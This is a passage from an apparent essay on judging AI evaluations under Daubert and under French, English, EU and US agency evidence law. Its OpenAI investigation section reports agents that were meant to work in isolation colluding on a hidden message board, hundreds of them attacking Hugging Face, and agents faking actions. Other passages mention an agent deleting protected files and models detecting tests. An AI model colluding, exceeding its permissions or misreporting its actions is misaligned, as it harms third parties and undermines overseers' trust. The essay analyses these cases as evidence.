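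Kaur also reviewed eight widely used sets of safety tests. Seven have enough prompts to support a 95% bound of 1%, if the prompts are independent. But one of the eight uses safe prompts to test whether a model refuses too much, and another is a multiple-choice quiz. Neither measures how often a model produces harmful output, so a judge should find that neither fits a claim about that rate, however many prompts it has. Chouldechova and colleagues, whom Kaur cites, concluded that researchers rarely meet the conditions for comparing attack success rates between systems. Kaur agrees with such criticisms but thinks that calling the tests worthless goes too far.

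*Daubert*'s peer review factor is hard to apply to evaluations, because a company may replace a model before a journal can find reviewers. Outside review of a company's own safety case is probably a better equivalent. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI doing AI research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about model use, which METR thought was little evidence of overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. A judge could make the same criticisms under Rule 702(b) and (d).

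An older standard for handling records is SP 800-86, a guide to digital forensics that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2006. It divides the work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. An evaluator who followed it would have logs that are hard to challenge, but the guide doesn't cover how many trials are enough.

### Scoring watermark detectors against *Daubert*

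Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, combined that guide with the *Daubert* factors into a scorecard. They applied it to detectors for watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that make AI-written text recognisable. They tested three methods: KGW, Unigram and an open-source version of Google's SynthID-Text. For each method, they generated 30 short watermarked texts and had a small language model paraphrase them.

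Even before paraphrasing, the detectors missed 70% of KGW watermarks, 83% of Unigram watermarks and 80% of SynthID watermarks. Among valid paraphrases of the texts they did catch, all lost the watermark under KGW and Unigram, and 58 of 59 did under SynthID. Tamim and Khan concluded that all three methods pass on testing and peer review, fail on error rate and standards, and partly pass on general acceptance.

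Tamim and Khan's scorecard has 12 criteria worth up to five points each, plus three conditions that every method must meet. Unigram met the conditions and scored 40 out of 60, the minimum for "conditionally forensic ready", despite missing more watermarks than either of the other methods. Tamim and Khan rightly present this as a lesson about the limits of points systems. Points for documentation and speed can make up for a detector that seldom works, but good documentation shouldn't make an expert's opinion admissible if the method is bad. *Daubert*'s factors aren't a checklist with a pass mark either, so a judge learns little from hearing that a method meets two of the five.

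The scorecard also omits the distinction between positive and negative results. KGW's detector flagged 9 of 30 watermarked texts and none of 237 unmarked ones, so its false alarm rate is probably below 1.6%. On those figures, a positive result is at least 19 times as likely from a watermarked text as from an unmarked one. That ratio is based on only 30 watermarked texts, and it would be less certain still if many of the 237 were paraphrases of the same originals. A negative result is only 1.4 times as likely from an unmarked text as from a watermarked one. A judge could reasonably admit a positive result from KGW and exclude a negative one. SynthID's positive results are much weaker evidence, with a ratio of about 3.7 to 1, because its detector flagged 10 of 184 unmarked texts.

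Tamim and Khan imagine a defence lawyer who paraphrases the text in evidence and shows that the watermark has gone. This wouldn't undermine the original result, because removing a watermark by paraphrasing doesn't show that the original text lacked one. Forgery is a better objection, since the studies Tamim and Khan cite show that people can fake these watermarks.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

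METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, investigating how much AI is speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews, reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and took no payment apart from free use of AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

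Under *Daubert*, that interval would be an incomplete answer about error because it depends on METR's main method. Other methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR published all these results, and a judge should want to see them all. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called the guess substantially uncertain. That guess would be the easiest part to exclude under *Joiner*.

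The larger problem is that readers can't see important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the ground that it could help other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose this, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second expert would be useful.

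METR may well have had sufficient data, but in a lawsuit the side that called its staff as experts would have to prove it. A judge could limit who saw Anthropic's data but could hardly let METR's staff rely on it while keeping it from the opposing expert. If Anthropic managed to withhold the data, METR's staff could probably still testify about the benchmark index, but not give opinions that depended on that data.

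Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that its public argument is only the part of a stronger case that it is allowed to publish. That could be true, but a court can't give weight to an argument it hasn't heard. Mowshowitz also supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let some outsiders see the evidence without making it public.

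The redactions don't seem to have made METR deferential. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that they went looking for it. METR (2026) had less independence in its September summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, for which it relied mainly on information from Anthropic. Anthropic could also edit the text before METR approved it.

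### The investigation at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face produced strong evidence of what happened but weaker evidence of why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

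The investigators' first set of data would have worried the judges in *Freeman*, because OpenAI had chosen its roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. Agents that behaved differently could have been missing. After the investigators pointed out the data's limits, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set, selected by a simple search for use of the message board. The investigators then ran a check that would have helped the expert in *Freeman*. They took 100 random messages and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, and a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

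Three investigators had six days to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote over a thousand pages. The model was itself under investigation, since about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of it. It made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. They estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had faked, though all the fakes they found were small and obvious.

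These problems matter much more for the finding that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test scored them than for the finding that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, which the messages directly support. To defend the finding about motive in court, the investigators would need an error rate for their AI analysts. They could get one by having people analyse a random sample of transcripts without seeing the AI analysts' conclusions.

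Nobody outside OpenAI can test how the main model would behave in a similar situation, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier cases. Without such an investigation, an expert could testify to what these agents did in July, but not to how often such agents behave that way.

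OpenAI requested the investigation and limited its dates, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI also allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. In a footnote, the investigators say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Rule 702 doesn't require an expert to be independent, and judges usually leave bias to cross-examination. An opposing lawyer would certainly use that footnote, but it seems a poor reason to exclude the evidence, particularly as few experts are so candid.

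### *Daubert* as a general standard

Companies and governments rely on evaluations far more often than courts do, and some might want to apply *Daubert* themselves. The main argument for doing so is that evaluators would have to state exactly what they are claiming and how wrong they could be. Tamim and Khan cite a 2009 National Research Council report, which found that courts had accepted bite marks, hair comparison and other forensic methods for decades without adequate proof that they worked. People could accept AI evaluations without adequate proof too, if they get used to reading "no harmful outputs observed" as "safe".

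Daubert's questions about testing and error rates apply well to findings that a behaviour occurred or that it occurs at some rate. When a test finds no failures, evaluators should ask which failure rates the result rules out, rather than what the error rate is. Peer review and general acceptance need more adapting. If the company agrees, an evaluator could meet the purpose of both by giving a rival evaluator the prompts, the logs and access to the same version of the model. Needing the company's agreement is a weakness, because evaluators, unlike judges, can't order disclosure.

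The case against applying *Daubert* to third-party evaluations is that courts and AI companies make different decisions. If a judge excludes an expert's evidence, the trial continues, and whoever has the burden of proof may lose. A company deciding whether to release a model must either release it or wait, and it may have to choose long before anyone could measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A strict reliability test would also exclude weak early warnings, which are often the only warnings available in time. For example, METR did not publish its view of Anthropic's July models until November.

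How bad a mistake would be also matters, but Rule 702 doesn't account for it. Kaur shows how to include it. Suppose the company thinks it equally likely that its agent fails in 1 in 10,000 jobs, which would be unacceptable, or in 1 in 20,000, which would be fine. Even with equally reliable evidence, the right decision depends on which mistake would be worse, and by how much. If releasing an unacceptable agent would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, the company should wait until it has seen 92,097 jobs without a failure. If the delay would be worse, it should release the agent now, without testing it.

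Evaluators should therefore ask *Daubert*'s questions about a test but not exclude the evidence if it falls short. A test of 300 jobs that can't show an agent is safe may still be the best information the company has, and discarding it would make the decision worse. Somebody also has to decide in advance what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If the company may release the agent unless outsiders prove it dangerous, 300 jobs without a failure are more than it needs, but it needs another 29,656 if it must first show that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 jobs.

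## Courts and regulators that use other tests

US federal judges hold *Daubert* hearings mainly to protect juries from unreliable experts. In many other places a judge or an official decides the facts, and nobody checks the evidence beforehand in quite this way. The applicant's expert would face different objections to the surrogate in a Paris or London court, or before a US agency. The applicant might also have easier ways to find out how the screener works.

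### France

Le Merrer and colleagues describe a principle of fairness in French civil courts, under which a judge refuses evidence obtained illegally or unfairly, however good it is technically. They add that a judge may still admit such evidence if the party had no other way to support its claim and the infringement was proportionate to what was at stake. An auditor who could have used a less intrusive method is less likely to benefit from this exception.

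Since 2022, French law has moved in the auditor's favour. In December 2023, the full bench of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, ruled on the case of an employer that had secretly recorded an employee and used the recordings to justify dismissing him. It overturned the appeal court's refusal to consider the recordings, holding that a civil court cannot exclude evidence solely because it was obtained unfairly. The judge must weigh the right to prove one's case against the rights infringed, and may admit the evidence if it is indispensable and the infringement is strictly proportionate.

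The applicant would have difficulty showing that the 10,000 invented applications were indispensable. The vendor could argue that the applicant should have requested its records under Article 145 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which lets a judge order a party to hand over evidence before a lawsuit begins if there is a legitimate reason to preserve or establish it. If the vendor often updates the screener, the applicant could fairly reply that the March version might have disappeared before a judge could act.

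French criminal law is more favourable to testers. Since 2006, the Criminal Code has provided that discrimination is an offence even if the victim applied only to expose it. But the provision refers to people who actually applied, so it doesn't fit invented applicants well.

French law has no equivalent of the *Daubert* factors for a civil judge to apply once evidence is admitted. The law fixes the value of a few kinds of proof in advance, but Le Merrer and colleagues note that algorithmic results aren't among them, so the judge decides freely how much they prove. But the Cour de cassation held in 2012 that a civil judge who must consider an expert report commissioned by one side can't base a decision on it alone. The applicant would therefore need other evidence to support the surrogate, such as the screener's decisions on real applicants.

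The judge can also appoint an expert, which is common in French civil cases. If the vendor still had the March version, that expert could run paired applications on it while both sides watched, and nobody would need the surrogate.

### England and Wales

In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises the UK government on law reform, proposed a statutory reliability test for expert evidence in English criminal cases. The government didn't enact it, and much of its substance went into the Criminal Practice Directions instead. Admissibility is still a matter for the common law, as the minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) confirm, but the Directions list factors that a judge may take into account:

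- the extent and quality of the data, and the validity of the methods used to obtain it;
- whether the expert explains how safe any inference is;
- whether the opinion takes proper account of the margin of uncertainty in the results;
- whether other specialists have reviewed the material, and what they thought of it;
- how far the opinion relies on material outside the expert's own field;
- whether the expert had complete information and considered all of it;
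- where the opinion lies within the range of expert opinion, and why;
- whether the expert followed established practice or explained any departure from it.

The factor about inference is more useful for judging a surrogate than *Daubert*'s reference to a known error rate. An expert who reported only 95% fidelity would have given an error rate without explaining how safe it is to infer a gap between groups A and B. With the figures used earlier, fidelity alone left that gap anywhere between −4 and 16 points. Under the factor about the range of opinion, the expert would also have to address critics such as Rudin, who object to explaining closed models with surrogates.

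The judiciary has also changed the chapter on experts. The Academy of Experts' *Criminal Procedure Rules changes for experts* (2025) reports that amendments took effect on November 18, 2025, including a new requirement about what an expert's report must disclose.

English civil courts focus more on whether they need an expert at all. Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a party can't use expert evidence without the court's permission, and the court must restrict it to what the case reasonably requires. The judge can also order both sides to share a single expert. Since civil juries are rare, most disputes about reliability become disputes about weight. But the vendor could argue, more strongly than under Rule 702, that the surrogate isn't reasonably required because counting the screener's held-out answers already shows a gap.

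A rejected job applicant would normally go to an employment tribunal, which doesn't have to follow the courts' rules on admissibility. Under the Equality Act 2010, if the applicant proves facts from which the tribunal could conclude, without any other explanation, that the employer discriminated, the employer must prove that it didn't. The 6-point gap and some evidence about the applicant's own qualifications might be enough to shift the burden. Using a surrogate to narrow the margin of error from 4.2 points to 2.0 would then help the applicant less than it would help one who has to prove everything.

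The applicant still has to prove those initial facts. In *Royal Mail Group v. Efobi* (2021), a postman had applied unsuccessfully for many jobs within the company, which didn't call the decision-makers as witnesses. The UK Supreme Court held that the tribunal was entitled to draw no conclusion from their absence. An applicant who relied only on the vendor's refusal to explain its screener could also lose.

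### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out. In 1999, Parliament repealed a requirement that a party relying on a computer record in a criminal case show that the computer had worked properly. The Post Office later used records from Horizon, a faulty accounting system, to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* objects that anyone without access to the system is unlikely to be able to get the evidence needed to rebut the presumption.

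Members of the House of Lords tried to abolish the presumption in March 2026. Under their amendment, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), computer evidence could be admissible if nobody challenged it, if the court thought that nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the postmasters, said the minister seemed determined to deal with the problem through procedure rules instead. He also said that, according to a letter from the minister, France requires parties to show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols.

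Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system, according to Parallel Parliament. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment she had sponsored, so Parliament did not have to answer the question in legislation.

The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) record concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer had worked. The committee approved draft rule changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The draft seems to have been narrower than the amendment, since it was meant to promote compliance with existing hearsay law. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on June 29, did not change the parts on experts and hearsay, and the presumption appears to still be in force.

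A surrogate could help to rebut the presumption, but simpler evidence will often be enough. If a program that should treat identical files the same way gives different answers for two copies of one file, the recorded answers are evidence that something is wrong. The presumption also wouldn't defeat the applicant's main complaint, because a screener that penalises group B may be operating exactly as its developers designed it. The presumption could also help the applicant's expert, because the court would presume that the expert's logging software had worked.

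### Product liability in the EU

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt national rules under a new law on defective products, according to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*. The law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, and it counts software as a product. A claimant still has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier:

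1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court then requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. It can order measures to keep trade secrets confidential.
3. If the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulties because of technical complexity, but shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes whichever of the two is too hard to prove.
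5. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

This partly solves the Catch-22 over access that Cen and colleagues found in US litigation. At step 1, an outside test only has to make the claim plausible, not prove the case, and a rough surrogate or a few recorded failures could be enough.

The directive would not help the rejected applicant, however, because according to its recitals, discrimination alone should not trigger liability. The business whose files the coding agent deleted couldn't use it either, because only natural persons can claim, and they can claim for lost data only if they don't use it professionally.

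Suppose instead that somebody asks the agent to tidy a folder at home, and their family photographs disappear. If they can restore the photographs from a backup at no cost, they may have no material loss to claim for. If they can't, the research group's finding that the agent deleted protected files in 6 of 400 test jobs would help make their claim plausible. The company would then have to disclose the evidence it had about the failure, such as its own tests and logs.

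An agent that rarely fails can still be the likely cause of a loss. Suppose the agent deletes protected files in 1.5% of jobs like this one, while other causes, such as a failing disk or the owner's own mistake, make files disappear in 0.1%. The agent would then cause about 15 of every 16 such losses. The company could dispute both rates, but it couldn't fairly argue from the agent's good behavior in 98.5% of jobs that the agent probably didn't cause the loss.

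According to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, the EU's Court of Justice had already ruled in 2015 that a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator could count as defective if it belonged to a group with a significantly higher failure rate than normal, even without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. This reasoning could suit software well, because every copy of a version is normally the same. But a court would need to know what failure rate is normal, and there is no settled figure for coding agents.

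The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. A company that had already deleted the old version of its agent could argue that it had not breached this duty. Outsiders' records of the old version, or a surrogate trained on them, would then matter again.

### Other EU rules for the screener

EU discrimination law shifts the burden of proof much as the Equality Act does. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired somebody else, but that a court may consider the employer's refusal to disclose any information when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

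The applicant might also get an explanation under data protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the system had actually applied. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

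That is close to what the applicant wants to know about the screener. The right covers automated decisions, so the employer might reply that a recruiter made the choice. The vendor's explanation could also be wrong, so someone would still have to check it by testing the screener.

The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Article 92 of the AI Act allows it to evaluate a model if the company's documents aren't enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these powers.

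An evaluator appointed by the Commission would rarely need a surrogate for a question that more queries could answer. But these powers belong to the Commission, so private claimants can't use them to inspect a model. More access also wouldn't remove every problem with evaluations, because a model that can detect when it is being tested could detect the Commission's tests too.

### US judges without juries

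Rule 702 still applies when a US federal judge tries a case without a jury, but judges usually apply it less strictly. In *United States v. Brown* (2005), the Eleventh Circuit reasoned that a judge has less need to screen expert evidence that only the judge will weigh. The Seventh Circuit held in *In re Salem* (2006) that a judge sitting without a jury may admit expert evidence provisionally and disregard it later if it proves unreliable.

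This could matter to the applicant because Title VII, the federal employment law on race and ethnicity, allows two main kinds of claim. A claim of intentional discrimination can go to a jury if the applicant seeks damages, while a claim that a neutral practice disproportionately excluded one group normally goes to a judge. The expert's opinion on rates, the strongest of the three, mainly supports the second kind. A judge might therefore hear the whole opinion, including the surrogate, and decide afterwards whether the surrogate added anything to the count of the screener's answers.

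This leniency has limits. In *UGI Sunbury v. A Permanent Easement* (2020), the Third Circuit threw out a judge's award for land crossed by a gas pipeline. The landowners' expert had valued the land by comparing it to damaged goods, and the appeals judges found that too speculative to satisfy Rule 702, even in a trial without a jury. A ruling that relied on the raw gap from an uncorrected surrogate could be overturned for the same reason.

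### Evidence before US agencies

Agencies have even more freedom to admit evidence. In formal hearings under the Administrative Procedure Act, they may receive any oral or documentary evidence, though they should exclude what is irrelevant or unduly repetitive. Their decisions must rest on reliable, probative and substantial evidence. Courts have long defined substantial evidence as what a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion, which is a lower standard than the civil one of more likely than not.

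In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a former construction worker sought disability benefits. A vocational expert told the agency that the country had 360,000 jobs he could still do, relying partly on private surveys that she refused to hand over. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that her refusal didn't automatically prevent her testimony from being substantial evidence, although it could count against her testimony in some cases.

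An agency could therefore rely on an evaluation even if the evaluator kept part of the log confidential. That would make it easier to use work like METR's assessment of Anthropic, much of whose evidence is redacted, but it would also make errors harder for the company or the public to find. The Seventh Circuit has been stricter than the statute might suggest. It wrote in *Niam v. Ashcroft* (2004) that the spirit of *Daubert* applies to agency hearings too.

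When an agency makes a general rule instead of deciding one person's case, courts ask whether it considered the relevant data and explained a rational connection between the facts and its choice. They usually defer to its scientific judgment, but not if it ignores evidence that its method doesn't work. The Environmental Protection Agency used a laboratory test to predict what would leak from treated aluminium-smelting waste in a landfill. The real liquid contained much more of some pollutants than the test predicted, but the agency kept using the test. In *Columbia Falls Aluminum v. EPA* (1998), the D.C. Circuit held that its continued use of the test was arbitrary, because a model must have a rational relationship to the reality it is supposed to represent.

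The laboratory test was a stand-in, and the agency already knew about its failures. An agency would be in much the same position if it kept using a surrogate after an update raised the surrogate's disagreement rate from 5% to 25%. A court would probably be more forgiving if the agency had measured the error and corrected for it.

### Possible new US laws

In *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, Afroze (2026) argues that US courts should borrow from the EU's AI Act when they consider forensic AI in criminal cases. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation and automatic logs. Afroze argues that courts should presume a system's output inadmissible if its documentation is missing, and should treat missing logs as a break in the chain of custody. A proposed Federal Forensic AI Evidence Act would write such standards into US law.

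This would address a weakness of *Daubert*, under which nobody has to prepare the evidence until a lawsuit begins. But complete documents don't prove that a system is accurate, and the vendor writes most of them. A judge would still need test results for the kind of case in dispute.

Congress could also have courts decide whether the government may block an AI model. If a law allowed this only when the government showed that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, evaluations alone would rarely be enough. Suppose outside evaluators switch off a model's safeguards and it completes a dangerous biology task in 30 of 100 attempts. That is strong evidence that the model can do the task under those conditions, but the government would probably also have to show that the released product's safeguards would fail and that someone with the means to cause a catastrophe was likely to try soon.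 Testing could help show that the safeguards would fail, but showing that someone was likely to try would take other evidence, such as intelligence reports. If that evidence were missing or inconclusive, the company could release the model, even if its own tests were far too small to show it was safe.
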